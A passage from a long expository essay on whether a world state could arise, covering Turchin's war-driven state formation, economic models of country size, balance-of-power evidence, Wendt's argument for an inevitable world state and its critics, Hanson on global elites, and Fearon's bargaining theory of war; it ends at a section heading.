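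The 65 per cent figure comes from favourable settings, though the simulation still explained around half of the variation or more across a broad range of settings. A more serious limitation is that the historical maps don't show institutions. They show that large states appeared where the new methods of war spread, but not whether those states grew by selection for cooperation. Cavalry might have helped rulers conquer and police large areas even if their subjects had become no more cooperative.

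Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) compared war with rival explanations more directly in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. They used Seshat, a databank of world history that covers 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and 1900. For each region, they asked which conditions in one century predicted a society's size, levels of hierarchy and sophistication of government in the next. They tested 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, social class and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, in more than 100,000 combinations. Only war and agriculture had a consistent effect on all three outcomes. The best single predictor was the joint spread of cavalry and iron.

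Here military technology again stands in for the intensity of war, so cause and effect may run the other way. Large states might simply have been able to afford better weapons. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) found that state size played no major role in changes to military technology, which makes this less likely. Still, most of the tests come from one group of collaborators with a long-standing commitment to the theory. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, later simulated the same continents and could match history only by adding particular advances in farming and warfare at particular places and times. War may well have favoured large states in general, while accidents of invention did much to determine which ones arose and when.

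### Why states stop growing

States have often broken up, which is puzzling if size wins wars. Part of the explanation is that states can conquer more territory than they can govern. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, many societies shrank because they failed to develop institutions that could control a larger area. Turchin and Gavrilets describe an earlier simulation with a similar result. When war was frequent, some states conquered a large part of the map and later broke up, because subordinate communities seceded whenever they expected to fight off the state that ruled them.

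Large states tend to split along the boundaries of the units they grew from. The Carolingian Empire, which united most of western Europe around 800, first broke up into France, Germany and a kingdom between them. France then broke into duchies, and many of the duchies into counties. France contained at least 29 independent powers by the end of the ninth century and 55 a century later.

Economists have a simpler account of the limits on size. Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, treat the size of a country as a trade-off. A larger country can spread the cost of a government over more people, but those people will disagree more about what the government should do. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, use a convenient version in which all countries are the same size. The cost to each person is:

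Cost = δS + φ/S

Here S is each country's share of the world, φ is the fixed cost of running a government, and δ measures how much people lose when their government also serves people with different preferences. As S grows, the first term rises and the second falls. The total is lowest when S = √(φ/δ).

Suppose φ is 1 and δ is 100. The best size is then one tenth of the world:

| Number of equal countries | Cost of differences | Cost of government | Total |
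|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 2 | 52 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |

In this example, a world state is as bad as a hundred tiny countries. It would become the best arrangement only if governments became a hundred times more expensive to run, or if differences in preference became a hundred times less important. The required change grows with the square of the starting number of countries. Taagepera found an effective number of 24 countries by area after the Soviet breakup. If the world started with 24 equal countries, the ratio of φ to δ would have to rise 576 times. Nobody has measured φ and δ for the world, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests why a long trend towards larger states could stop well before a single world state.

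Alesina and Spolaore expect democracy to produce more countries than would be efficient. In their model, people far from the centre of a country pay the same taxes as everyone else for a government that suits them less. If they can vote to leave, they often will, even when the average person would be better off if they stayed.

The trade-off is a strong objection to a world government that runs schools, welfare and taxation for everyone, but a much weaker one to Wendt's minimal world state, which would leave those to its members. People may disagree less about whether their neighbours should be able to invade them than about how to educate children. But a second layer of government has a cost, which is central to Gancia and colleagues' explanation of modern history.

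### Trade with and without empire

Gancia and colleagues try to explain why growing trade coincided with a fall in the number of countries in the nineteenth century and a rise after 1945. International trade rose from about 2 per cent of world output in 1820 to 8 per cent a century later, fell to about 5 per cent between the world wars, and had passed 20 per cent by 2010.

In their model, borders block part of this trade, because merchants in some industries do not trust foreign courts to enforce their contracts. Joining two countries removes the border. Cheaper transport makes each border more costly, so countries have a reason to grow. The best size becomes:

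S = √(φ / (δ − βγ))

Here β is the share of industries that need a common legal system to trade, and γ is the gains from trade, which rise as transport gets cheaper. In the example above, the best number of countries falls from ten when βγ is 0 to eight when it is 36 and five when it is 75. As the number falls, people accept governments that suit them less in exchange for a larger market.

Countries can also remove the barriers by treaty, forming an international union that sets common rules for markets while each country still runs its own schools and welfare. The union has a cost, κ, because two levels of government need to coordinate. If κ is 65 in the example, the union is worth having only when βγ exceeds 75. Beyond that point, the same growth in trade that had enlarged countries makes large ones unnecessary, and the world goes back from five countries to ten, now with a shared market.

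The model can also accommodate empires. For a time, powerful countries may prefer conquering markets to negotiating for access, since they can impose their own preferences on their colonies. As trade grows further, empires become so large that differences within the ruling country are a burden, and a union becomes preferable to another war. Higher costs of war, as with the world wars and nuclear weapons, would make this change happen sooner. But Gancia and colleagues point out that costly war alone would explain why empires ended, not why international unions then appeared.

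Gancia and colleagues' historical evidence covers most decades from 1870 to 2010. Before 1945, countries whose trade had grown were more likely to gain territory in the following decade. After 1945 they no longer were, and members of the World Trade Organization or its predecessor were more likely than other countries to lose territory. Gancia and colleagues call these findings "far from conclusive". Britain and France were early members with large empires to lose, so the collapse of colonial rule, rather than trade agreements, might explain much of the connection between membership and lost territory.

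If the model is right, economic integration is no longer a reason to expect political mergers. Integration would end in a single worldwide union that regulates markets but has no monopoly on force. Such a world would pass neither Weber's test nor Wendt's, and it would have removed one of the main economic reasons for merging politically. A union might later acquire powers over security, but only for reasons outside the model, because Gancia and colleagues treat unions purely as economic agreements.

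### Rivals and geography

States may also stay separate because they resist whichever one threatens to dominate. According to balance-of-power theory, weaker states ally or arm themselves against the strongest, so no state should be able to conquer the rest. If this were always true, it would be one of the best reasons to doubt that conquest could ever produce a world state.

*Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (William Wohlforth and colleagues, 2007) examines eight cases from outside modern Europe, together covering more than two thousand years, and finds no general tendency towards a balance of power. One power often came to dominate, as Assyria did in the ancient Near East, Rome in the Mediterranean and Qin in China. Potential allies left the fighting to one another, or made separate deals with the rising power until it was too late to stop it. A conqueror's success depended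 heavily on whether it could administer the territory it took. Systems also became more balanced when they expanded to include outside states.

These findings make consolidation by conquest look more feasible than modern European history does. Unlike earlier systems, the present one covers the whole world, so no new power can enter from outside and restore the balance, as outsiders sometimes did in the past. But none of the eight systems had nuclear weapons, which may let a state that is losing a war do unacceptable damage to the winner.

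Europe is the main example of lasting division. No state has ruled most of it for long since Rome, while China was repeatedly reunited. A popular explanation is that mountains and seas divide Europe into separate regions. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested this in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023) with a simulation that started from small independent territories on a detailed map of terrain and farmland. Neighbours fought, richer territories tended to win, and rough terrain made conquest harder. In the simulation, China usually united and Europe usually stayed divided.

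Rough terrain was enough to produce this difference but not necessary. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues removed the effect of terrain and left only differences in farmland quality, they got much the same result. Northern China had one large area of very productive land from which a state could conquer the rest. Europe's good land was more scattered, so several states could grow strong at once.

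Turchin's account offers another explanation for the contrast, since western Europe was largely sheltered from the steppe. The explanations are compatible, and all imply that the obstacles to unification vary with place and technology. Aircraft, for example, can cross mountains that stopped armies on foot. But there are still several centres of wealth and power, and they are likely to be a more lasting obstacle than terrain.

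### The missing enemy

Even if these obstacles give way and only a few states are left, the forces that favoured every earlier merger might not favour the last one. A larger state was useful because it could defend itself against other states, and a world state would have no others to defend against.

Turchin and Gavrilets ask where a world state would find "the external threat that would keep it unified". They conclude that, unless humanity found some new basis for large-scale cooperation, a stable world state is unlikely and any that formed would quickly break up. Their example is the European Union. Its six founding members covered almost the same area as the Carolingian Empire, and fear of the Soviet Union helped keep their quarrels in check. After that threat disappeared, members found it harder to agree, and they failed to form a common economic policy in the financial crisis of 2008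 and 2009. Turchin and Gavrilets also blame the Union's rapid growth to 27 members without any new level of organisation between the members and the centre.

The example looks weaker now. Britain has since left, but the Union kept its common currency through the crisis and borrowed jointly on a large scale in 2020, when the common danger was a pandemic. Tokugawa Japan also fits the argument poorly, since it stayed united from the early 1600s to the 1860s and faced hardly any foreign military threat for most of that time. It was one country with a common language, so we can learn little from it about governing the whole world, but it suggests that a state can last for many generations without an active enemy.

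Turchin's statistical tests show that war helped large states to arise, mostly in agrarian societies. None of those states was alone in the world, so the tests cannot measure what happens when the last rival disappears.

Timothy Waring, Zachary Wood and Eörs Szathmáry (2023) make the related argument in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions* that selection has acted as a ratchet in human history. Groups with better tools, laws and organisation could take more from their environment, and they grew and spread at the expense of other groups. This repeatedly produced larger groups and heavier use of natural resources. The resulting environmental problems are now global, and solving them will probably require global legal and technical systems.

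Selection is unlikely to supply those systems in the way it supplied earlier ones. Competition can improve how villages are organised because there are many villages and the better-organised ones spread. It can't improve the organisation of the whole world in the same way, because humanity has only one world. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry therefore estimate that humanity lacks the population structure needed for global traits to evolve. Competition between existing groups makes things worse, because each group gains by using more resources and giving up less to the common good.

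They write about the environment rather than world government, but their argument applies to both. It gives more reason to doubt that a world state would be well organised or stable than to doubt that one will form. If two large alliances remained, for example, competition between them would still favour the better organised one, and the winner could absorb the loser. This selection would stop only after the last merger, when the winner had no competitors left.

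Having no outsiders could also help a world state survive. According to Turchin and Gavrilets, new European powers repeatedly arose on the frontiers of old empires, usually after three centuries or more of contact and conflict. A world state would have no such frontier, so its challengers would have to come from inside, where it would have some chance of stopping them from arming.

Shared dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and damage to the climate could take the place of the outside enemy that a world state would lack. The state might be able to keep people's loyalty by protecting them from these dangers. But a country that fails to prepare for an invasion suffers for it, while one that fails to cut its emissions can leave the effort to others, because most of the harm falls on them. Fear of a return to war between states is probably a better substitute, because a province that broke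 away and armed itself could expect to become a target. That fear may fade, however, as people forget what such wars were like.

Another reply is that people can design institutions rather than wait for selection to produce them. Turchin and Gavrilets allow for this, writing that "neither history nor evolution is destiny". A world government could copy methods that have worked in large federations, and it could let its regions try different policies and adopt the more successful ones. The agreement to protect the ozone layer shows that governments can build an effective global institution without an outside competitor. But that agreement needed only a narrow set of rules about a few chemicals. A government with a monopoly on force would be far harder to design, and its designers would have no earlier example at that scale to learn from.

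## Alexander Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

The wars and economic pressures that merged states in the past might stop doing so before only one is left. Wendt argues that another force would still lead to a world state: people want others to recognise them as having rights, and in the long run they will not accept less. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes him as perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations, and cites his claim that a world state is inevitable as a sign that scholars were again taking world government seriously.

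Scholars in this field use "anarchy" for the absence of any authority above states, whether or not those states are at war. In these terms, Wendt's argument has six premises and a conclusion:

1. Individuals and groups want others to recognise them, and they struggle until they get recognition.
2. Under anarchy, groups can pursue this struggle through war.
3. Anarchy also gives states a reason to develop better weapons and to copy those of their rivals, so war becomes more and more destructive.
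4. Every arrangement short of a world state leaves some people or groups without secure recognition.
5. No such arrangement can last, because those people keep struggling and the cost of fighting keeps rising.
6. A world state that recognised everyone equally would be stable.
7. The system will therefore keep changing, with setbacks, until it becomes such a state.

Wendt uses "recognition" to mean being accepted by others as an independent subject whose rights they must respect. A slave has none, and a peasant in pre-revolutionary France had less than a noble. Wendt distinguishes recognition from esteem, such as a reputation for intelligence or virtue, which no state can guarantee. He thinks people want recognition as much as they want physical safety, citing the soldiers, revolutionaries and suicide bombers who give up their lives for it. Groups want it too, because a foreign state that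 does not recognise a group may kill people merely for belonging to it.

### Kant, Hegel and the idea of an end-state

Kant and Hegel both thought conflict moves history towards an end, but neither expected that end to be a world state. Kant expected republics to form a peaceful federation and keep their sovereignty. Wendt finds Kant less certain about this than his reputation suggests, because he seems to give the federation powers of enforcement in an early essay, then settles for a voluntary federation as second best in the later *Perpetual Peace*. Hegel thought the struggle for recognition between individuals ends when they become equal citizens of a state, but he expected states to stay separate and keep the right to go to war.

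Wendt applies Hegel's reasoning about individuals to states. As Lee summarises it, a world state would resolve struggles between states as an ordinary state resolves those between individuals. Wendt also thinks Hegel failed to foresee how much technology would raise the cost of war and enlarge the area that one state can govern.

Wendt's method is teleological, meaning that he explains a process partly by the end it moves towards. Few social scientists accept such explanations, except perhaps for what people do on purpose. Wendt replies with the example of a puppy, which does not try to become a dog but will become one unless disease or death interrupts its growth. He argues that an account of that growth would be incomplete if it never mentioned the adult dog. He denies that this means the future causes the present, because the puppy's DNA guides its growth by limiting what its cells can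 do.

Wendt argues that the structure of anarchy and the rules states share about how they may treat one another play a similar role in world politics. When events threaten the system, its members adopt stricter rules, which solve the old problem but create a new one. The rules keep changing until they produce an arrangement with no internal tendency to break down.

Wendt does not claim that a world state will develop on a schedule, whereas an embryo grows on a fairly fixed one. In a January 2003 draft, he expected a world state within 100 years. He later revised this guess to 100 to 200 years, but his argument does not depend on either figure.

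### The five stages

Wendt worked out five stages by asking what problems of recognition a world state would have to solve. He doesn't expect history to match them closely. The world may skip stages or fall back, but he holds that any setback will eventually lead to a larger advance.

In the first stage, a system of states, all states are enemies and none has rights that the others respect. If one of two neighbours is much stronger, it conquers the other. Conquests could continue until one state ruled everyone, but the conquered would try to break away unless the conqueror recognised them as full subjects. If it did recognise them, the world would go straight to the final stage. If the neighbours are equally strong, the growing cost of preparing for war eventually leads them to accept each other's existence. Wendt suggests that something like this led to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648.

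States in the second stage, a society of states, recognise one another's sovereignty. They no longer try to destroy each other but still fight limited wars, for example over territory. Better weapons make even these wars very destructive. Soldiers also have less reason to risk their lives, because other states already accept the existence of the group they are fighting for. Wendt expects people to press their leaders to give up war, but leaves open whether this requires democracy.

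The third stage is world society, in which states settle their disputes peacefully. They now recognise foreigners, to some extent, as individuals with a right to live. But no state has a duty to help another, so a revolution that brought an aggressive government to power would endanger the country's neighbours. Suppose countries A and B are at peace, and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile army on a border that used to be safe, so A has a reason to defend B. States that think this way are more likely to survive, and in time they form permanent alliances.

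The result is the fourth stage, collective security, in which every state treats an attack on one as an attack on all. But states still take part voluntarily, so any of them could leave and rearm. Each also keeps the right to decide on its own that certain outsiders are enemies and to kill them. Wendt calls the step from here to a world state the most difficult in his argument, because these weaknesses could just as easily lead back to war.

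Wendt gives three reasons to expect movement towards a world state. People will remember how bad the earlier stages were. States that already defend one another will find it hard to justify refusing to make that duty binding. The third reason, which he considers crucial, is that individuals and small states will keep demanding an enforceable right to recognition, because recognition is not secure if it depends on the goodwill of the strong.

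Great powers have the most to lose by joining a world state. Wendt expects them to join once staying out becomes worse for them, as destructive weapons spread to the people they ignore and weaker states combine into new great powers. In 2003 he gave North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples of such threats. Neither has had the effect he predicted. The United States responded to al-Qaeda's attacks with wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and to North Korea's nuclear tests with sanctions and missile defences. So far, threatened great powers have found it easier to strengthen their own defences than to give up sovereignty.

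In the fifth stage, the world state, individuals and states lose the freedom to use organised violence on their own authority and gain rights that a common power enforces.

### Must unequal recognition break down?

Wendt gives two reasons why an unequal order cannot last. The first is that suppressing people who want recognition takes a lot of resources, and rule by force is less efficient than rule that people accept. The second comes from Hegel's story of the master and the slave. The master wants recognition, but because he regards the slave as worthless, the slave's recognition is worthless to him too. He can get valuable recognition only from people he treats as equals.

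Hegel's story is less convincing when there is more than one master. Slave owners and nobles could get recognition from their peers without freeing anyone. A great power can likewise get the respect it wants from its allies and other great powers.

The difficulty of suppression is a better reason, but it varies with technology. Wendt considers that new weapons make war more destructive. He pays less attention to the possibility that new surveillance methods will make repression easier. Bostrom thought such surveillance could help keep a singleton in power.

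Wendt accepts that unequal orders have survived for long periods. He explains that people may put their safety first, find it hard to organise a revolt, or have learned to think they deserve no better. These explanations are plausible, but they make it hard to test the premise that people want recognition, because any revolt counts as evidence for it and obedience can always be explained by something holding people back.

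Even if every unequal order eventually falls, another unequal one may replace it. China's dynasties fell repeatedly over two thousand years, and until 1912 another emperor always followed. Wendt needs the stronger claim that the replacements tend to become more equal over many collapses. The abolition of slavery and the end of the colonial empires support that claim, but they cover only the last two or three centuries.

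### Can deterrence stop the process?

Wendt draws on the political scientist Daniel Deudney to explain the effect of weapons. Hobbes thought individuals needed a government because even the weak can kill the strong, whereas states were much harder to destroy. Deudney argues that nuclear missiles have removed this difference by making states easy to destroy, so states now have the same reason to accept a common power that individuals once had. Deudney concludes only that a union is probable. Wendt adds that anarchy itself drives arms races, so the weapons that push states to unite did not arise by chance.

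The philosopher Gregory Kavka made two objections to this kind of argument, and Wendt accepts both. First, a state that starts a nuclear war cannot expect to survive it, so the threat of retaliation gives states a protection that individuals without a government lack. States may therefore prefer a nuclear stand-off to a world state, as they did in the Cold War. Second, Hobbes gave people a reason to obey an existing government, but before one exists, nobody can safely disarm first, even if everyone would be better off under it.

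Wendt adds the struggle for recognition because he concludes that fear of war is not enough and that people's identities must change too. But deterrence also weakens that part of his argument. In the second stage, people turn against war because they are dying in it. If nuclear weapons prevent war between the great powers, fewer people die, and there is less pressure to move to the next stage. In a 2014 talk, whose transcript was published in 2015, Wendt called major war between states "almost impossible". The less likely such a war is, the less reason a great power has to give up its sovereignty to prevent it.

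A stand-off could still fail, and a 1 per cent chance of failure each year would add up to a 63 per cent chance within a century. The survivors of a limited nuclear war might well want a world government, but a large enough war could destroy the states that were supposed to form one. Wendt says that a puppy becomes a dog unless disease or death intervenes. The same exception applies to the world, since the weapons that are meant to push states towards unity are also among the things most likely to destroy them.

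### Would a world state give people the recognition they want?

A world state could meet Weber's definition and still be despotic if its subjects accepted it as rightful. Wendt thinks such a state would not last, because the people it treated as inferior would keep struggling for recognition. He argues that only a world state that recognised everyone equally would be stable, and that such a state is unlikely to be despotic. He admits that its citizens would have little influence over a distant government, but says citizens of large democracies already live with this.

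Wendt responds to the problem of nationalism by arguing that the breakup of empires supports his theory. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects. They fought for their own states, and Wendt thinks they can now join a larger union as equals, by consent. This is a reasonable account of decolonisation, but a theory that predicts both mergers and splits is hard to refute by counting states.

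Recent independence movements are harder for Wendt to explain. Scots have had the same legal rights as other British citizens for generations, but 45 per cent of those who voted in the 2014 referendum chose independence. Wendt could answer that they wanted recognition as a group, and that a minimal world state could easily give it to them, since an independent Scotland would be one more member and would not threaten the common authority. A group that wanted its own army, free of outside control, would be a much bigger problem for his argument.

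Wendt also asks who would recognise the world state. If a stable identity depends on recognition by someone else, a state with no outsiders might lack one. He answers that its members would recognise it, and that it could define itself against its own past, as Germany does against the Nazi state. He calls the past a functional equivalent of an outsider, because it cannot actually recognise anyone. Lee mentions critics who deny that identity requires a contrast with an Other. If they are right, a world state does not need this substitute, but the master in Hegel's story also has less need of the slave's recognition.

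### Does the end-state explain anything?

We can be confident about how puppies develop because we have watched many of them grow up, but there is only one world system, and nobody has seen it finish developing. Wendt calls this a hard problem and suggests three kinds of evidence: the long fall in the number of political units, the histories of existing states, and computer simulations. All three can support the claim that political units tend to merge, but existing states formed among rivals, so their histories cannot show what happens at the last step, which would leave no rivals.

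A puppy's DNA reliably produces a dog because it comes from a line of ancestors that all grew up and reproduced, while selection removed the lines in which development usually failed. The world system has no ancestors, so no comparable process has fitted its rules to a particular end. Its rules might still lead to a world state, but its resemblance to an embryo is no reason to think so.

Wendt's argument therefore depends on whether each stage is unstable and whether the way out leads towards a world state. If both are true, the conclusion follows without any appeal to an end-state, and such an appeal cannot make up for either being false.

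E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* rejects teleology because early events limit the choices open to political institutions later. Wendt allows for many routes to the same destination, so this objection holds only if some routes lead to a dead end, such as a durable nuclear stand-off or an efficient tyranny. Fischer, in a thesis on early modern Europe, adds that at the time of the Peace of Westphalia there was little sign that the territorial state would become the standard form. This warns against reading the outcome back into the past, although an outcome can be likely even if nobody expects it at the time.

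### Shannon's objection

Wendt helped found constructivism, which holds that states' interests and identities result from how they treat one another. He coined its best-known slogan, "anarchy is what states make of it." In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) accuses him of abandoning this approach. Shannon argues that Wendt neglects human agency even though he relies on it, and that calling a world state inevitable draws attention away from the choices and conditions that could make one possible.

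Wendt replied in the same issue with *Agency, Teleology and the World State*. He had already defended a place for agency in the original article, where he argued that people choose how and how quickly they reach a world state, and remain responsible for what they do on the way, even if the outcome is fixed. He also thought that belief in a coming world state could help bring it about by giving governments a reason to bargain early for good terms. But he warned that people might use the same belief to justify war against those who resisted, and he named Nazism and Bolshevism as examples of what such faith can lead to.

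Free choices can add up to a predictable result when no single choice matters much, as when thousands of drivers produce a rush hour. But the last steps to a world state would depend on a handful of great powers, any one of which could refuse. Wendt writes that it may take them some time "to see the light", but this is a hope about what particular governments will decide, so Shannon's objection seems right on this point.

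### The later argument from morality

By the time of his 2014 talk, Wendt had changed the argument. He still thought a world state was inevitable, but he now held that the case for its desirability was essential to explaining why it would come. This change deals with a gap in the older theory. If every country became a liberal democracy and none wanted to fight, war would no longer push them towards union, so something else would have to.

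The contradiction Wendt proposes is between what liberal democrats believe and how sovereign states behave. Liberals think everyone has the same basic rights, but states restrict people's movement and opportunities according to where they were born. A liberal society would not tolerate an army that killed hundreds of bystanders while fighting gangs in Cleveland, yet Iraqis had no redress when the American invasion killed thousands of them. Believers in democracy think power should be accountable to the people it affects, many of whom live abroad. A people cannot settle the matter by voting to exclude foreigners, because someone must first decide who gets a vote.

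Wendt concedes that nobody could force the United States to join. He expects Americans to join eventually because they want recognition that others give freely, and because they would find it hypocritical to stay out.

People can live with such contradictions for a long time. The United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal but abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war. People can also resolve a contradiction by giving up the universal principle. And Wendt's minimal world state would leave part of this contradiction in place, since countries could still keep out foreigners because of where they were born.

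Wendt gave this talk at Hiram College in Ohio, where the political scientist Timothy Burns replied to him. In *What's Wrong With a World State*, Burns (2015) said that the evidence did not support inevitability, but he mostly discussed whether a world state would be good. He argued that people learn courage, honesty and self-restraint from particular traditions that they love and would make sacrifices for. He thought a state devoted to equal recognition would have to weaken those traditions, because each ranks some ways of life above others. Such a state would police private attitudes as well as public conduct, and the differences that survived would matter about as much as flavours of ice cream. Burns gave the European Union as an example of the danger, describing it as rule by distant regulators.

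Burns also thought Wendt had misunderstood Kant. Faster communication makes a large state easier to administer, but Kant's deepest worry was that a people would lose the ability to govern itself, and technology could make that worse.

Much of this does not apply to a body that controls only organised violence, because it would have no power over schools, churches or speech. But such a body also could not make member states treat their citizens as equals, and Wendt's theory implies that people without equal recognition will go on struggling. Wendt could give the world state enough power to protect everyone's rights, which would make it more stable on his theory but more objectionable to people like Burns. Or he could keep it minimal and accept that it would leave unmet some of the demands that are supposed to create it.

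The disagreement also affects the prediction. If a world state's desirability is part of why it would arrive, then its arrival depends partly on how many people can be persuaded that it is desirable. Burns, a citizen of a liberal democracy, heard the moral case and urged his audience to fight a world state "with everything you've got". If many others continue to agree with him, the last step to a world state may never happen.

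## World authority by agreement

Wendt concedes that nobody could force the United States into a world state, so the great powers, at least, would have to join by choice. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, proposed a voluntary union in which the princes of Europe would sign a permanent treaty giving up the right to make war on one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a congress would judge their disputes, and every member would take up arms against a state that defied its rulings. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the union so clearly in everyone's interest that it would last forever if it existed for a single day, but he did not expect the sovereigns to agree to it. He wrote that only a revolution could create the union, and that the revolution might do more harm than the union would prevent for ages.

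### Routes to a voluntary union

States might avoid Rousseau's revolution by handing over power a little at a time. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* describes the European Union as the usual model. Governments that would have refused to join a European state accepted one institution after another, each of which slightly reduced their sovereignty. But they kept control of defence. The Union could not stop Britain, then a member, from joining the Iraq war, nor could it stop the war in Bosnia. The Union's history is good evidence that states will gradually delegate control of markets, but not that they will delegate control of their armies.

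The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* describes a world government as highly unlikely any time soon but notes some trends in that direction. Younger and better-educated voters are more supportive of immigration and, in Europe, of EU institutions. Fear of climate change, pandemics and financial crises has also made some political leaders more receptive to strong global governance.

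A catastrophe might speed up the process, as Bostrom suggested. The two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, and many people once supported going further. *Is World Government Inevitable?*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, cites a poll from March 1951 in which 49 per cent of Americans wanted to turn the United Nations into a world government that controlled every country's armed forces, including those of the United States, and 36 per cent were against.

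In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic weapons in the Baruch Plan. It wanted the controls to be working before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, the plan's failure left both countries free to continue their atomic projects, as the plan's drafters had quietly intended. Serious talk of world government had largely disappeared by the 1950s.

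So lack of public support was probably not the main problem, and it may not be now. In a note added in July 2026, Hanson puts recent worldwide support for a democratic world government focused on global issues at about 72 per cent. But poll respondents give up nothing by supporting such a government. People who like the general idea may change their minds when they learn how many votes their own country would have.

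A new religion or ideology might make people want union for its own sake. Assadi asks what someone living in AD 600 would have expected to happen in the Middle East and North Africa. A forecast based on the relative strength of the Byzantine and Persian empires would have seemed sensible but missed the rise of Islam, which united most of the region within about a century. Hanson's post gives the example of China, where thinkers during the centuries of war before 221 BC disagreed about a great deal but agreed that only a single monarch over the whole known world could bring peace. That belief helped the empire survive for two thousand years.

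In both cases, though, the first union came mainly through conquest. Ideology has been better at holding large states together than at creating them peacefully.

Assadi finds it much easier to imagine nearly every country joining a world government voluntarily than every country doing so. A union formed by consent might therefore eventually use force on the last few. Bertrand Russell recommended this in a 1950 essay that Hanson quotes. The English-speaking countries would form an alliance, offer others economic and military inducements to join, and finally threaten any great power that still refused. Russell thought that by the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, returned to barbarism or united under one government, but none of these happened.

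### One elite in many countries

Hanson has suggested a route to world authority that would require no treaty. In *The World Forager Elite* (2020), he asks why so few countries break ranks when regulation holds back a useful technology. A country that permitted what the others banned should gain an advantage. Yet most countries copied American rules on aviation and the radio spectrum, and China did not defy the others on human cloning, though many people had expected it to. In early 2020, health authorities around the world planned to treat the new coronavirus much like earlier viruses, but then nearly all switched to lockdowns and masks.

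His explanation is that elites in different countries talk to one another and form a consensus, which regulators everywhere feel pressure to follow because a regulator who departs from it will get far more of the blame if something goes wrong. Hanson compares this to a band of foragers, who gossip about a problem until they agree on what to do, after which anyone who resists loses status. Nobody is in command, although some people have much more influence than others. Assadi cites this post and a later one, *The Coming World Ruling Class* (2021), for the argument that national elites could merge into one global elite and gradually become a kind of world government.

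Readers of the first post offered simpler explanations. Regulators may converge on good practice, or politicians in many countries may face the same public anger after an accident. The agreement was also less complete than Hanson implies. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020, and in 2021 Britain deliberately infected volunteers in a COVID-19 trial, an approach Hanson said had been rejected everywhere.

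A shared elite also doesn't guarantee peace. The rulers of Britain, Germany and Russia were cousins in 1914, and their countries still went to war. An elite that agreed about cloning might split over Taiwan, and each country's army would still obey its own government. To meet Wendt's definition, the people in charge of those armies would have to act as a team even when their countries' interests conflicted.

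Elite agreement could restrain some kinds of competition long before it became a government. In another post, *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson complains that over-regulation by elite intellectuals already severely limits evolutionary pressures. But he observes that policy varies far more over time than between countries, so a consensus that restrained competition in one generation might not do so in the next.

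### Why states may refuse a bargain that benefits them all

The most influential account of why such bargains fail is *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995). It starts from a puzzle: war is costly, so rational states should be able to find a settlement they all prefer to fighting.

Suppose two countries dispute resources worth 100. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of them in a war, and each country would lose 10 by fighting. The first country can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the second can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives the first country between 50 and 70 would therefore be better for both than war.

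This is why Fearon rejects some familiar explanations of war. No authority exists to stop states from fighting, and the winner may gain more than it loses, but neither fact explains why the two sides did not settle beforehand. He finds two convincing reasons why they might not.

One obstacle is private information. Each government knows things about its own forces and resolve that the other does not. If the first country thinks its chance of winning is 80 per cent, it will demand at least 70. If the second thinks the first country's chance is only 40 per cent, it will concede at most 50, and they will not agree. They cannot solve this just by talking, because a weak state has a reason to claim that it is strong in order to get better terms.

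Strong states sometimes have reasons for secrecy too. Many Russians looked down on Japan's army before the war of 1904–5, and a historian Fearon cites suggests that Japanese concealment may have been partly responsible. Assadi gives the example of American nuclear weapons, where proof that they could survive a surprise attack might also help an enemy plan one.

The other reason is that states cannot commit to keeping a bargain. Assadi imagines that both countries agree on the 60 per cent figure, so they give the first country 60 per cent of the disputed resources. That country is now stronger, and nothing stops it from making new demands. Suppose its gains raise its chance of winning a war to 80 per cent, while the costs of war stay the same. The second country can now expect only 20 − 10 = 10 from a war, so the first can demand as much as 90.

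| | First country | Second country |
|---|---|---|
| War at the start (average result) | 50 | 30 |
| A 60–40 split that both keep | 60 | 40 |
| A 60–40 split, then a new demand | 90 | 10 |

Both countries would prefer a lasting 60–40 split to war. But if the second country expects to end up with 10, it does better to fight at the start, when it can expect 30. The first country may intend to keep its word, but it cannot prove that it will still want to once it is stronger.

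Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but he finds this explanation weaker because states can usually offer compensation or draw lots. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Although only one body can have the final say over the world's armed forces, states could share control of that body by dividing up votes or taking turns in office. They would, however, have to trust one another to keep to the arrangement.

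A world government could enforce agreements between states, but nobody could yet enforce the treaty creating it. Members would give up their armies in return for promises about votes, taxes and rights, and would then have few ways to hold the new government to those promises. Ukraine made a similar bargain in 1994. It agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea twenty years later.

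Members could protect themselves against an abusive world government by keeping national armies under a common command, as Wendt's definition allows. But the more easily a member could use its army for this purpose, the more easily it could also use that army to leave.

### Inspections, deposits and treaty machines

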